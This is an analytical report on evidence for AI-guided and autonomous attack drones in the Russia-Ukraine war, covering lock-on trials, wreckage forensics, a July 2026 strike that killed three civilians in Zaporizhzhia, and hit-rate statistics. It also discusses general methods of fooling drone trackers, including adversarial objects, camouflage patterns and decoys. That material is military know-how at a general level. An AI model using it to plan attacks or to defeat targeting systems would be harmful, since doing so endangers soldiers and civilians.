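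### Spider's Web

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked aircraft at Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks parked nearby, in a raid it called Spider's Web. Ukraine said that drones which lost their signal had used AI to find and strike their targets, according to a Business Insider headline reproduced on the Institute for the Study of War's page *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The page also quotes one sentence from the article, which cites an institute report as finding that neither country was yet fielding AI drones at scale.

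Both statements can be true. Spider's Web was a single operation against about the easiest targets for machine vision. A parked bomber is large, looks like little else on an airfield and doesn't move, so planners could choose it long before the drones took off. Success there would be little evidence that machine vision could track a truck moving along a tree line.

We know from the burned aircraft that drones hit them, but not how far those drones relied on onboard guidance, because an aircraft that a pilot destroyed by video looks the same as one that a drone destroyed alone. "Find" is also vague, since it could describe a drone that flies to a spot marked in advance and homes in on the aircraft parked there, even though a person chose the target. Ukraine's security service knows which of its drones lost contact, but it also had a strong incentive to make the raid sound as advanced as possible.

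### Missed dives and missing video

Evidence of failures tends to come from the defender, who is left with the wreckage. Shumlianskyi, who drew on Russian examinations of Hornet debris, mentions misses in which the automatic lock-on failed to account for small obstacles or restricted the drone's maneuvers too tightly. One of his photographs shows a Hornet that had attacked a truck without success. A tracker finds the truck in the picture, and a cable or thin branch in front of the truck may hardly change that picture. A pilot who still had video and noticed the cable could fly around it.

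Russian investigators see the Hornets that missed or were shot down, and Ukrainian units publish footage of the ones that hit. Neither group counts all the launches, so a hundred clips of burning trucks could come from 120 flights or from 1,000.

All footage from a drone's own camera has a less obvious bias. The drone destroys itself, so any onboard recording is usually lost and only video sent by radio survives. If a Ukrainian unit publishes a first-person clip that runs right up to a truck's windshield, the video link was working until then. Such clips therefore leave out the strikes lock-on is meant for, in which the pilot loses the picture. The exceptions are strikes filmed by a second drone, strikes in which only the command signal failed, and intercepts like the one on NIP Tysk, because a Russian receiver closer to the drone may pick up video that no longer reaches the pilot.

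Some footage isn't genuine. In *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*, the Institute for the Study of War counted at least 10 Russian regiments and brigades in video that it judged or suspected had been altered with AI. One Russian military blogger repeatedly posted such video of the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade and credited it with taking seven settlements more than 10 km beyond the Russian front line. The institute doesn't consider the practice widespread in the Russian army. The clips concern village captures, not drone strikes, but strike footage is no harder to alter.

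Wreckage can sometimes resolve questions that video can't. According to LB.ua, analysts concluded from debris that a Molniya that killed three people at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had selected its target itself.

### On the test range

Controlled tests can, in principle, avoid the selection problem in combat footage because testers record the misses too. Ukraine held its largest published trial of lock-on in September 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI guidance*, describes it as the first to test several makers' drones in a single scenario with clear criteria. Brave1 is the government's defense technology cluster. Each of seven companies had to fly a multirotor drone 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 m away, and hit it while the pilot kept his hands off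 the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

This is better evidence than any clip, because the ministry set the distance, the target and the pass mark, and it reported that one company failed. But two hits in three attempts is a lenient standard. If a module hits with the same probability *p* on every attempt, its chance of passing is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. A module that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits seven times in ten passes almost four times in five. If all seven products had a true hit rate of only 60%, the chance that six or more would pass would still be a little under one in four. The result is enough to rule out a technology that hardly ever works, but not to distinguish a good module from a middling one.

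The ministry's account mentions no jamming, bad weather, decoys or other vehicles near the target. For steering, a pilot who takes his hands off the controls is in nearly the same position as one who has lost the link. But letting go of the controls doesn't reproduce the interference that breaks up the picture while he tries to mark a truck.

An FPV trial earlier in the year did include jamming. Ukrinform's *New-generation Ukrainian FPV drones tested at proving ground* cites Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who said that drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 km and struck targets under various kinds of electronic warfare. Only "some" of the systems completed every task. The ministry's own notice, *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, likewise credits "some of the tested models" with high effectiveness. Neither account describes the new type of drone as using lock-on,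 so the partial success may reflect better radios as much as better software. The contrast between the trials is still suggestive, since six of seven passed a hands-off run at a vehicle with no mention of jamming, while only some of the systems from the eight manufacturers completed every task with jamming and longer flights.

The September trial also gives a rough measure of progress since May 2025, when a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said that FPV cameras couldn't recognize targets at 500 m and that drones had trouble homing in on moving ones. Terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones, he said, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to use it. Sixteen months later the ministry set a moving vehicle at 500 m as the target, and most makers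 succeeded. Their drones were fairly large, with propellers or frames of more than 10 inches and payloads of at least 2 kg, so the smallest FPV drones may not have caught up.

### Twenty minutes off course

The trial in which a V-BAT scout photographed a car for a D4 attack drone tested a different ability, finding a particular object again without a pilot. The American company Shield AI and its Ukrainian partner Iron Belly are developing the method. The V-BAT took pictures of the car from every angle and of the route, and the D4 used both to find its way, the Kyiv Independent reports. The D4 went off course in the rain, but the operators deliberately did not intervene, and it reached the car and swooped over it several times.

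A drone that strays for 20 minutes uses up a lot of battery and gives the enemy 20 minutes to shoot at it. The practice car also stayed parked, whereas a truck on a supply road would probably have left, leaving the drone to compare its pictures with an empty parking place or another vehicle. Similar cars nearby would have been the hardest part of the test, but the newspaper mentions none. And because the D4 only swooped, the trial did not test the final dive, in which Hornets have reportedly missed.

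Still, the result suggests that a blurred camera doesn't always end the mission. The D4 recovered because it had time and its software could go back to stored images. A quadcopter diving at a truck from 300 m has perhaps 12 seconds and may never reacquire the truck.

Test results and footage are most consistent for large vehicles in the open. Videos show Lancets hitting howitzers and launchers and Hornets hitting trucks, and drones from six Ukrainian makers hit an armored vehicle on a range. The two also match, more loosely, in showing that small disturbances, such as rain on a lens or an obstacle in the flight path, matter a great deal. There is almost nothing to compare for camouflaged vehicles or people under trees, because the clips are missing and the ministry didn't test those targets.

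### Distance and pixels

Many of these failures start with how little detail a small camera captures. A camera with a 90-degree field of view, pointed straight at a target, covers a strip about twice as wide as its distance from the target. If it records 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about a meter at 500 m.

| Distance | A 6 m truck seen from the side | A standing person, 1.8 m tall |
|---|---|---|
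| 20 m | 150 pixels long | 45 pixels high |
| 100 m | 30 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 500 m | 6 pixels | about 2 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 3 pixels | about 1 pixel |

A lens with a narrower view enlarges everything but shows less of the surroundings, and the teams that passed the ministry's test presumably had a better camera than the one imagined here. The arithmetic still explains why a manufacturer would complain about 500 m, and why soldiers report shorter distances than the brochures do. The low resolution also affects whom the drone hits, because nobody can tell a rifle from a shovel in two pixels. A pilot who locks on at that distance relies on other information, perhaps from a reconnaissance drone with a better camera. The software doesn't have that information.

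### What the laboratory adds

Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, ran controlled tests of whether a person being followed by a drone could draw it dangerously close by carrying an object designed to mislead its tracker. They presented the work at a computer security conference in February 2026. They first built their own tracking drone and used their knowledge of its tracking model to design the object. In every flight test, the drone came close enough for someone to catch it, interfere with its sensors or make it crash. They then tried three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI NEO and the HoverAir X1, without knowledge of the software inside, and report demonstrations that ended with the drone captured or crashed.

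Much of the earlier research altered recorded video and measured whether the tracker lost its target. The flight tests also include the effect of tracking errors on the drone's path. An error changes where the drone goes and therefore what its camera records next, so a small error can grow. Attack drones have this feedback too, which is one reason a tracker's score on recorded video is a poor guide to its hit rate.

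The study's results apply only partly to weapons. Its drones mostly followed people from within 20 m, a distance an attack drone flying at 25 m/s covers in less than a second. Consumer drones are also designed to keep their distance, so coming too close is a failure for them but not for an attack drone. A 100% success rate at making drones approach therefore doesn't mean lock-on would fail 100% of the time.

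Trackers on cheap attack drones are probably also vulnerable to deception that works on a DJI product, since DJI likely has more engineers and better cameras than a small wartime manufacturer. Military developers may have trained their software against such tricks, but outsiders can't check.

Xie and colleagues also treat a tracker that merely loses its target as a temporary problem, since the operator can select the target again. A hobbyist loses only a few seconds of film this way, but nobody can reselect the target for an attack drone without a link. If its tracker fails during the dive, the drone is left with no target or the wrong one.

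### Stripes and dummies

Russian crews have tried their own forms of deception. In June 2026, during the Ukrainian campaign against supply roads, pictures appeared of Russian trucks painted in zebra stripes. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, asked two specialists whether this might confuse the drones' software. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy thought that patterns missing from the training images would certainly affect a detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, but expected any one pattern to work only until developers retrained the software on pictures of it, which he thought would happen quickly. A truck with a swirling design had already appeared. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group at the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, describes the underlying weakness as "brittleness", meaning that a model often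 depends on a few very specific features.

Both men were reasoning from how such software generally works, and neither reported a drone that had failed to target a striped truck. A spokesperson for Brave1 told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new Russian camouflage but declined to give specifics. He would probably have said the same whether or not the stripes worked.

The stripes should matter much less when a person picks the target, because, as Humphreys pointed out, a human easily sees through the disguise. Once the operator marks a striped truck, the software has to follow that patch of the picture, which bold stripes might even make easier. Paint would cause more trouble where software searches the road and proposes targets, or where it has to recognize the truck again after losing it.

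De Cubber also explained why developers might accept some brittleness. Software trained to find military buses shouldn't identify school buses as targets, he said. Loosening a detector to catch striped trucks would also make it mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones, and Hornets attack trucks on roads that civilians use.

Decoys, by contrast, are meant to be recognized as targets. China is supplying Russia with more and more inflatable models of military equipment to attract Ukrainian drones, according to Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) in the German newspaper taz. *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express, December 2026) describes dummy launchers left in plain view near real ones that crews had hidden much better. Those dummies are meant to mislead the people, and perhaps software, looking for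 targets during reconnaissance.

If a pilot locks onto an inflatable tank and the drone hits it, lock-on has worked, but the pilot misidentified the target. A first-person clip of the strike would look like a success because the video ends before the tank deflates.

The evidence on how software that selects its own targets fails is only suggestive. In November 2026 the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published pictures of mannequins in military gear at fake air-defense positions along roads in occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that the channel's analysts thought this was "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones". They were guessing at Russian motives. Ukrainian operators had been attacking air-defense teams of this kind since at least May, and the mannequins could just as well be meant to fool a human watching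 a poor picture. Militarnyi doesn't report any drone striking a mannequin.

Édouard Maurin fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he would profit if people believed that decoys fool machines. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), he describes faking a radio call from a trench in January 2025, which two Russian soldiers came out to check. That deception worked on people, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers "is my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects software trained on confirmed examples of a fake to learn to label it as one.

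If software still can't tell a soldier from a civilian, as Bondar said, a drone that attacks a dressed-up mannequin on its own would probably also attack a villager standing in the same place.

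## What recovered wreckage shows about Russian drones

When a Russian drone crashes, fails to explode or is shot down over Ukrainian territory, Ukrainian specialists can take it apart. Ukraine's military intelligence service (abbreviated in English as DIU, HUR or GUR) publishes photographs and lists of components on its War&Sanctions portal, and soldiers and independent experts post their own finds. Much of this work traces where the parts came from, because markings on a component can identify its maker and production date. In August 2026 the service reported finding a small Nvidia computer in a new Russian cruise missile. The computer was marked as made in March 2025, after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet in exile.

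A drone's hardware shows what it was able to do, but it is much harder to establish from debris who chose its target. The only evidence of what the crew had set the drone to do is in its stored data and software, and an explosion can destroy both.

| Trace in the wreckage | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna | Nobody could steer the drone or approve a target by radio after launch | Whether a person chose the object before launch |
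| Camera | The drone or its pilot used images | Whether the images served navigation, lock-on or target recognition |
| Onboard computer | The drone could run image software | Which software it ran |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could find its way without satellites | What it would attack on arrival |
| Readable recognition code | The software could pick out certain types of object | Whether it did so on that flight |

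A missing antenna is the strongest evidence of autonomous guidance when the rest of the drone is intact, because an explosion scatters light parts and some antennas are small enough to overlook. Fiber-optic drones don't need a control antenna either, so investigators also have to check for a spool of cable.

Wreckage overrepresents drones that failed, roughly the reverse of the bias in strike video, because a drone that jamming brought down in a field is more likely to be recovered and examined than one that reached a tank and exploded.

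### Drones that still had a link

Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as "Flash", reported in January 2024 that he had intercepted video from a Russian FPV drone with machine vision. *They evolve* (Euromaidan Press, 2024) reports that by early April the commander of Magyar's Birds, a Ukrainian drone unit, had examined a captured one. Ukrainian electronic warfare had brought it down in Kherson region. It carried an onboard computer, but also an antenna for an unusual frequency that common trench jammers didn't cover. According to the commander, the pilot only had to line the drone up with a target, and the drone then completed the attack on its own.

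The drone used lock-on, which explains why it had both a computer and an antenna. The Ukrainians captured it because jamming worked, perhaps by cutting the link before the pilot had marked a target.

In 2025 Ukrainian investigators began to report a more powerful computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module for robots and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. One drone that carried it was the V2U, a Russian attack drone. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Beskrestnov wrote in mid-May that the V2U was active in three areas of the front and flew 30 to 50 sorties a day. The article also mentions some indications of use since February. Ukrainian intelligence described the drone's key feature as an "ability to autonomously search for and select targets", in a statement reproduced in Hubina's (2025) *Ukrainian intelligence reveals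 components of new Russian AI-powered drone*.

The same service also found a modem in the V2U with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. The modem could let a pilot fly the drone by video over the phone network, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, an article on the Ukrainian site LIGA.net. The V2U may therefore have searched for targets alone, relied on a pilot to watch and mark them, or used both methods. Russia also reportedly flew V2Us in groups of two to about six (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). Group flight doesn't show which method they used, since several pilots can fly several drones.

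Wreckage from long-range Shaheds also leaves it unclear whether the drones could choose targets autonomously. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* reports that on June 19, 2025 Beskrestnov published photographs of a wreck with a camera, a vision module and a radio control link to Russia. Ukrainian intelligence then took apart a Shahed shot down over Sumy region that month and found an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) links this equipment to the ability to search for and strike targets autonomously. A Jetson Orin can run software that does this, if such software has been written and installed. But the module could equally well help an operator stay locked on a target he had picked himself, and the Shahed in Beskrestnov's photographs had the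 radio equipment for an operator to do so.

### The Molniya without an antenna

On July 1, 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defense minister, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer on board, had attacked an important Ukrainian site. According to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026), he called this a bad sign and said that Russia had earlier used the V2U to train its neural network, and that everything was moving toward fully autonomous navigation, target search and attack. An expert with access to the wreck can see that an antenna is missing, but his remark about full autonomy was a forecast. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* was more cautious, describing no "visible" antenna and a design that "suggests" more autonomy.

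Two days later Beskrestnov said that Russian forces were using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale against the city of Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors didn't work on them, 24 Канал reported. Such detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, so they miss drones that don't transmit. His claim of mass use is hard to reconcile with other Ukrainian accounts, in which Russia had been testing these drones there since May, though perhaps there were many tests.

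A drone without an antenna has no link to its crew, so it has no preset response to losing one. The crew makes its last decision before takeoff, and no one can call off the strike after that.

Russian forces don't build every Molniya this way. In July 2026 Beskrestnov also wrote that they had begun using long-range Gerbera drones to control Molniyas, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru. In November he showed a reconnaissance Molniya with a good camera and a radio modem, as 24 Канал reported. Investigators therefore need the remains of a given Molniya, or at least of others from the same attack, to say whether a pilot controlled it.

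### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces attacked gas stations in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, starting in the morning, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said a drone hit the grounds of one station and damaged cars there. By evening the emergency service had counted two dead and nine injured, among them an eight-year-old boy, according to the news site Головне в Україні. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old college student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The emergency service first gave Bubynets's age as 18.

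In August The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone to its target. Its reporters relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas that struck the city. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer killed 3 civilians* sets out their reasons:

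- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- The Russians launched the drones in waves.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules inside.
- The module's data wasn't encrypted, so experts could view the terrain images and read the code, which they said showed what types of target the drone had learned to recognize and attack.

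From this, the Ukrainians worked out how the drone attacks. An operator programs it to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station. As it approaches, the software looks for a type of object it can recognize, such as a propane tank, and steers the drone into it. On July 6, according to The Insider, the drone failed to maneuver around a building near the station and exploded close by before reaching a target.

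CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar, who wrote *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both statements cover only Russia, so they don't conflict with the unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones killed soldiers this way in 2024. Ukraine has also been testing drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets.

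### Which findings bear on the choice of object

Investigators have good evidence that no pilot was watching. The wrecks have no antennas, and receivers detected no signals from the drones in flight. Either observation alone could mislead. A receiver may not cover every band, and it could miss a mobile modem like the one in the V2U among ordinary phone traffic. But a modem also needs an antenna, and a fiber-optic drone, which is silent too, would leave a spool behind. Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so the blast probably doesn't explain the missing antennas.

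Without a link, no one could have watched the drone's video and locked on to a target. But a person may have chosen the object beforehand. A gas station doesn't move, and its tanks may be visible in satellite pictures. A planner could have marked one tank and stored its position or image in the drone, much as people photographed a parked car for the D4 attack drone in the Ukrainian trial. In that case too, the wreck would have the same camera and computer and no antenna.

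The terrain images show how the drone found the city and perhaps the station, but not what it would attack there. The launch in waves adds very little evidence, since Russia can also program simple drones to attack in groups.

The remaining evidence is the module's code. A list of object types, such as propane tanks, would mean the software was meant to look for anything that matched, while a picture or the coordinates of one tank would mean a person had already chosen the target. The Ukrainian experts say they found object types. They had the module and are probably competent to judge, but no published account mentions an outsider who read the code.

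Outsiders have confirmed some less important details. Ukrainian officials showed the Times reporters two unexploded drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module inside each. Nvidia confirmed from the photos that the modules were Jetson Orins. It said it doesn't sell them in Russia and can't track what resellers do with them. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the Times article, but Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, places the module and the readable software "inside the wreckage", which a reader would take to mean that drone. Investigators may well have found a module there too, but the public has only the officials' word for it.

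Ukrainian officials have reasons to present the strike as autonomous, since doing so strengthens their case for stopping the flow of Western electronics to Russia and draws foreign attention to a city that Russia attacks constantly. They also have a good reason not to publish the code, because it would show Russia what Ukraine had learned. An independent laboratory could examine the module without publishing the code, and its report would be stronger evidence than more photographs.

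A complete copy of the code would show what the software could do, but not whether it chose an object on this flight, as claimed. The drone hit a building first. It may have been heading for a tank it had recognized, or it may still have been following its programmed route when the building got in the way. The idea that propane tanks were the target is an inference from the software's training and from where the drone came down. A log of what the software detected in its last seconds could settle this, but neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions one.

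How much the software could choose also matters. The Ukrainians say a person picked the gas station. If the site had one row of tanks, the software picked only the point of impact, which is close to what lock-on does. If the software would have accepted any tank, truck or building of a known type within view, people had chosen only the place and the type of target, and the drone met the definition of self-selected targeting.

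In either case, a person sent an explosive drone to a city gas station during the day, when customers were likely to be there. The three people died because of that decision, whatever the software was looking for. Still, autonomy may have made things worse. A pilot with working video might have flown around the building, and would at least have had the chance to see the cars and break off.

### Russian accounts

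Russian media have mostly repeated the Ukrainian claims about the Molniya, and with some pride. On July 1, 2026, Life.ru, which receives money from a Russian ministry, presented the antenna-less Molniya as advanced technology that makes drones less vulnerable to Ukrainian jamming. Lenta.ru published *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* ("Russian Molniya attacked a target without a pilot") (2026) the same day. Both reports rest on Beskrestnov's post, so they don't confirm it. The claim can serve both a Ukrainian adviser who wants to raise the alarm and a Russian editor who wants to impress readers.

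A comment by Alexei Leonkov, a Russian military analyst, is slightly more independent. On September 4, less than two weeks after the Times article, he told Lenta.ru that AI helps the Molniya work effectively when jamming cuts the signal between the drone and its operator. He said every drone on the front line is beginning to use such a system. He described it as providing information about which targets are present, and he also discussed the Russian systems that had replaced Starlink. That sounds more like a drone with an operator than one with no antenna. Leonkov didn't say who makes the final choice, and his published remarks don't mention the gas station.

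### Maps, marks and types of target

Reports about Russian drones often treat navigating, tracking a target and choosing one as a single ability. Another Lenta.ru article from September 4 relays an interview in which Beskrestnov said that Russia was actively using Molniyas loaded with the parameters of desired targets, which were certain buildings and vehicles. According to the headline, the drones search for targets autonomously. But in the passage quoted, Beskrestnov describes visual navigation, saying that the drone needs no satellite signal because it orients itself by the picture it sees. "Certain buildings" could also mean particular buildings that a planner had selected, in which case the drone would only be finding its assigned target.

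In October 2026, Beskrestnov warned that Russia had equipped Geran drones to navigate by stored terrain images from Google maps (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). This makes the drones less dependent on satellite signals, but a person still chooses the target by entering the destination before launch.

Visual navigation is old, as the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, points out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (November 2026), a study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons published with the technology outlet AIN. American Tomahawk cruise missiles compared the ground with stored images in the 1980s, and the Russian Kh-101 missile does so with a unit that weighs about 20 kg. A computer the size of a credit card can now do the same work. According to Molfar, Russia uses one such module in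 the Geran-4, the Geran-5 and the Molniya.

According to the study, hardware of similar power is enough for lock-on, while more powerful modules such as the Jetson Orin can also detect and classify objects. A Jetson Orin is therefore somewhat better evidence of target recognition than a basic computer, because a designer who only wanted navigation could have bought something cheaper. It is still weak evidence, since the designer may have wanted better lock-on or taken whatever the resellers had.

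Molfar states as fact that Russia uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets and keep going after losing the operator, but it cites Ukrainian intelligence for weapons that search for and choose their own targets. The study also traces Russian interest in the technology through Russian records. These include talks in 2023 about a guidance system for FPV drones, which a co-founder of the drone maker Albatros reported to the Russian defense ministry, and patents for automatic recognition of military equipment that name a researcher at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. The records show that Russians wanted such software well before Ukraine reported finding it, but they don't prove that a Molniya carried it in July 2026.

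Molfar believes that Russia is deliberately moving toward full autonomy, more because of range than because of any single jammer. Without satellites or a network of relays, an operator can't watch a distant drone, so it can hit only fixed sites whose coordinates he already knows. A drone that chooses its own targets can also hunt moving vehicles far behind the front. By that reasoning, a gas station was an odd target, because visual navigation alone could have brought the drone there. The Russians may have wanted recognition for the last few meters, or they may have been testing software meant for other targets on an easy one.

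The study adds that an error rate of 25% wouldn't matter to the attacker, given how many cheap drones he can launch. That figure is illustrative, and nobody has published a measured rate. Suppose each drone in a group of six has a 25% chance of attacking the wrong object, independently of the others. The chance that all six do so is about 1 in 4,000, so the attacker can be nearly certain that at least one will attack the right object. There is also an 82% chance that at least one will attack the wrong object.

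## Hit rates, losses and production figures

Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers have given many figures for how often jamming defeats a drone and how much onboard guidance helps. Most began as estimates given in interviews, and a few changed meaning when others repeated them.

### What the loss figures count

The best-known loss figure, 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month, comes from *Meatgrinder*, a report on Russian tactics by Watling and Reynolds that the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) published in May 2023. In the full text, they write that Russian interference with satellite navigation "is contributing to" a loss rate of that size, so the total appears to include drones lost to other causes, such as being shot down by soldiers or flying into trees. The summary gives the figure in a paragraph on Russian electronic warfare, where it is easy to misread as the number of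 drones brought down by jamming.

A footnote in the RUSI report bases the figure on three interviews, which UAS Vision, a news site about unmanned aircraft, says were with unnamed Ukrainian officers in April and May 2023. Such officers might well know how many drones their units had asked to replace, but the report doesn't explain how they counted losses or whether they included drones that crashed into a target on purpose. It also doesn't give the number of flights. Losing 10,000 drones would be bearable over 200,000 flights, but over 20,000 it would mean that jamming and gunfire had nearly stopped Ukraine from using drones.

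The figure also went out of date quickly. Ukraine's forces received about 3 million FPV drones in 2025, or 250,000 a month, and crews never expected to get most of them back. When an army uses up drones on that scale, the number lost is a very poor measure of jamming, and the share of launches that end in a hit is more useful.

RUSI's next account, *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, came out in early 2025. Watling and Reynolds based it on visits in November 2024 and January 2025 to two air assault brigades, a marine brigade, a mechanized brigade, a jaeger (light infantry) brigade and some assault units. They describe it as a series of field notes, not an academic study. The officers' estimates are informed, but they describe particular brigades on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts that winter, and air assault and marine units may be better at flying drones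 than the average brigade.

An earlier estimate of hit rates comes from an unnamed Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in July 2024. Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, published that November, reports the official as saying that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30% and 50%, and that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%. The official called jamming the main problem but did not say what share of the failures it caused, which could be a third or nearly all of them.

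The Reset's *Drone Wars*, an early 2026 essay on the website of the British politician Tom Tugendhat, gives a lower figure. It says Russian jamming is so effective that only around 30% of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defenses, citing an article from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Drones that get through can still miss, and the defenses include nets and shotguns as well as jammers. The Azov officer's estimate of 10% for electronic warfare doesn't refute the essay's figure, because he was counting Russian efforts, not Ukrainian losses, and his unit flies larger drones that usually communicate by satellite.

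Any of these rates may have changed since. In June 2026 Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported that the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range attack drones, might be regaining some effectiveness after a long and steep decline. The FP-1 flies deep into Russia and faces different defenses from an FPV drone, but its decline suggests that pilots' 2024 estimates are a poor guide to 2026.

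### From 20% to 80%

The most widely quoted claim for onboard guidance is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It comes from a CSIS study of early 2025, which supports the figures only by reporting that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on them. The study doesn't specify how many interviewees there were, how many strikes they had in mind, or whether the 70–80% refers to all drones launched or only to those that locked on. The interviewees' agreement is much stronger evidence if each had looked at their own unit's records than if they had all heard the same estimate.

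The study also uses "autonomous navigation" for cruise control through jamming, finding a position from camera images, and lock-on, which help at different stages of a flight. Cruise control may get a drone to the target area more often, but the drone can still miss, and lock-on helps only drones that get that far.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law made the other prominent claim, telling the Kyiv Independent that his products had raised drones' hit rate from 20% to 80%. He called the results preliminary and said they came from one brigade. The newspaper doesn't name the brigade or report how many drones the figures cover. The brigade may have changed other things at the same time, such as its cameras or its choice of targets, and a company is likely to talk about the brigade where its product did best.

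| Source of the figure | Flown by hand | With onboard guidance | Sample and denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Ukrainian official, to Reuters, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | Around 80%, as a prediction | None published |
| Drone operators, to CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure | None published |
| "Multiple interviewees", to CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | None published |
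| Azhnyuk, to the Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | One unnamed brigade, no drone count |

The official forecast 80% before guided drones were in wide use, and the results claimed later were almost the same. The official may have been well informed and guessed right, or people in the Ukrainian drone industry may already have had 80% in mind and repeated it to Bondar and to journalists.

Reuters and CSIS both report a 30–50% hit rate for manual flight, but for different groups. Reuters' official gave it as the rate for most units after jamming had lowered it, while CSIS reports that only highly skilled operators achieve it. The benefit of lock-on depends heavily on the starting rate. Going from 15% to 75% multiplies the number of hits by five, but going from 40% to 75% less than doubles it. CSIS says that drones with autonomous navigation are three to four times more likely to succeed, which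 fits a pilot who starts at 20%. For one who starts at 10%, the study's own figures imply a sevenfold or eightfold improvement.

CSIS also reports that the new drones need only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. This is nearly the same claim as its hit rates, not separate evidence, since a hit rate of 12% means about eight drones per hit.

The sources also define a hit differently. The CSIS interviewees accept a "reasonable radius", while Azhnyuk speaks of hitting the end target. Counting only disabled vehicles would lower all the percentages, and might lower the lock-on figure most, because lock-on can't aim at a weak point.

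### Drones per hit

If every launch has the same chance *p* of hitting, the average number of drones per hit is 1/*p*. At 15% that is 6.7 drones, and at 75% it is 1.3. Some hits take more drones than the average, so a commander who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit has to plan for more, as the last column shows. The figures in that column hold only if each drone succeeds or fails independently of the others.

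| Hit rate per launch | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 22 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 7 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2 |

The assumption that drones fail independently is optimistic under jamming. If a truck carries a jammer that covers the frequency a crew uses, the crew's tenth drone will probably fail for the same reason as the first, and the true number in the last column is higher. Lock-on removes this shared cause of failure, which is one of the better arguments for using it.

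The rates in the table are per launch, but the 70–80% may apply only to drones that locked on. Other drones fail on takeoff, lose their link on the way, run low on battery or never find a target. If 40% of launched drones locked on and 75% of those hit, the hit rate per launch would be 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%, and each hit would take 3.3 drones instead of 1.3. The 40% is an assumption, as neither CSIS nor Azhnyuk gives the real share.

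The same assumption changes the comparison with manual flight. If ordinary pilots launch 100 drones with a 15% hit rate, and again only 40 come within sight of a target, then 15 of those 40 hit, or 38%. With lock-on, 30 of the 40 hit. Onboard guidance therefore doubles the number of hits, a large gain for an army short of pilots. Comparing 15% of launches with 75% of locks would wrongly suggest a fivefold gain.

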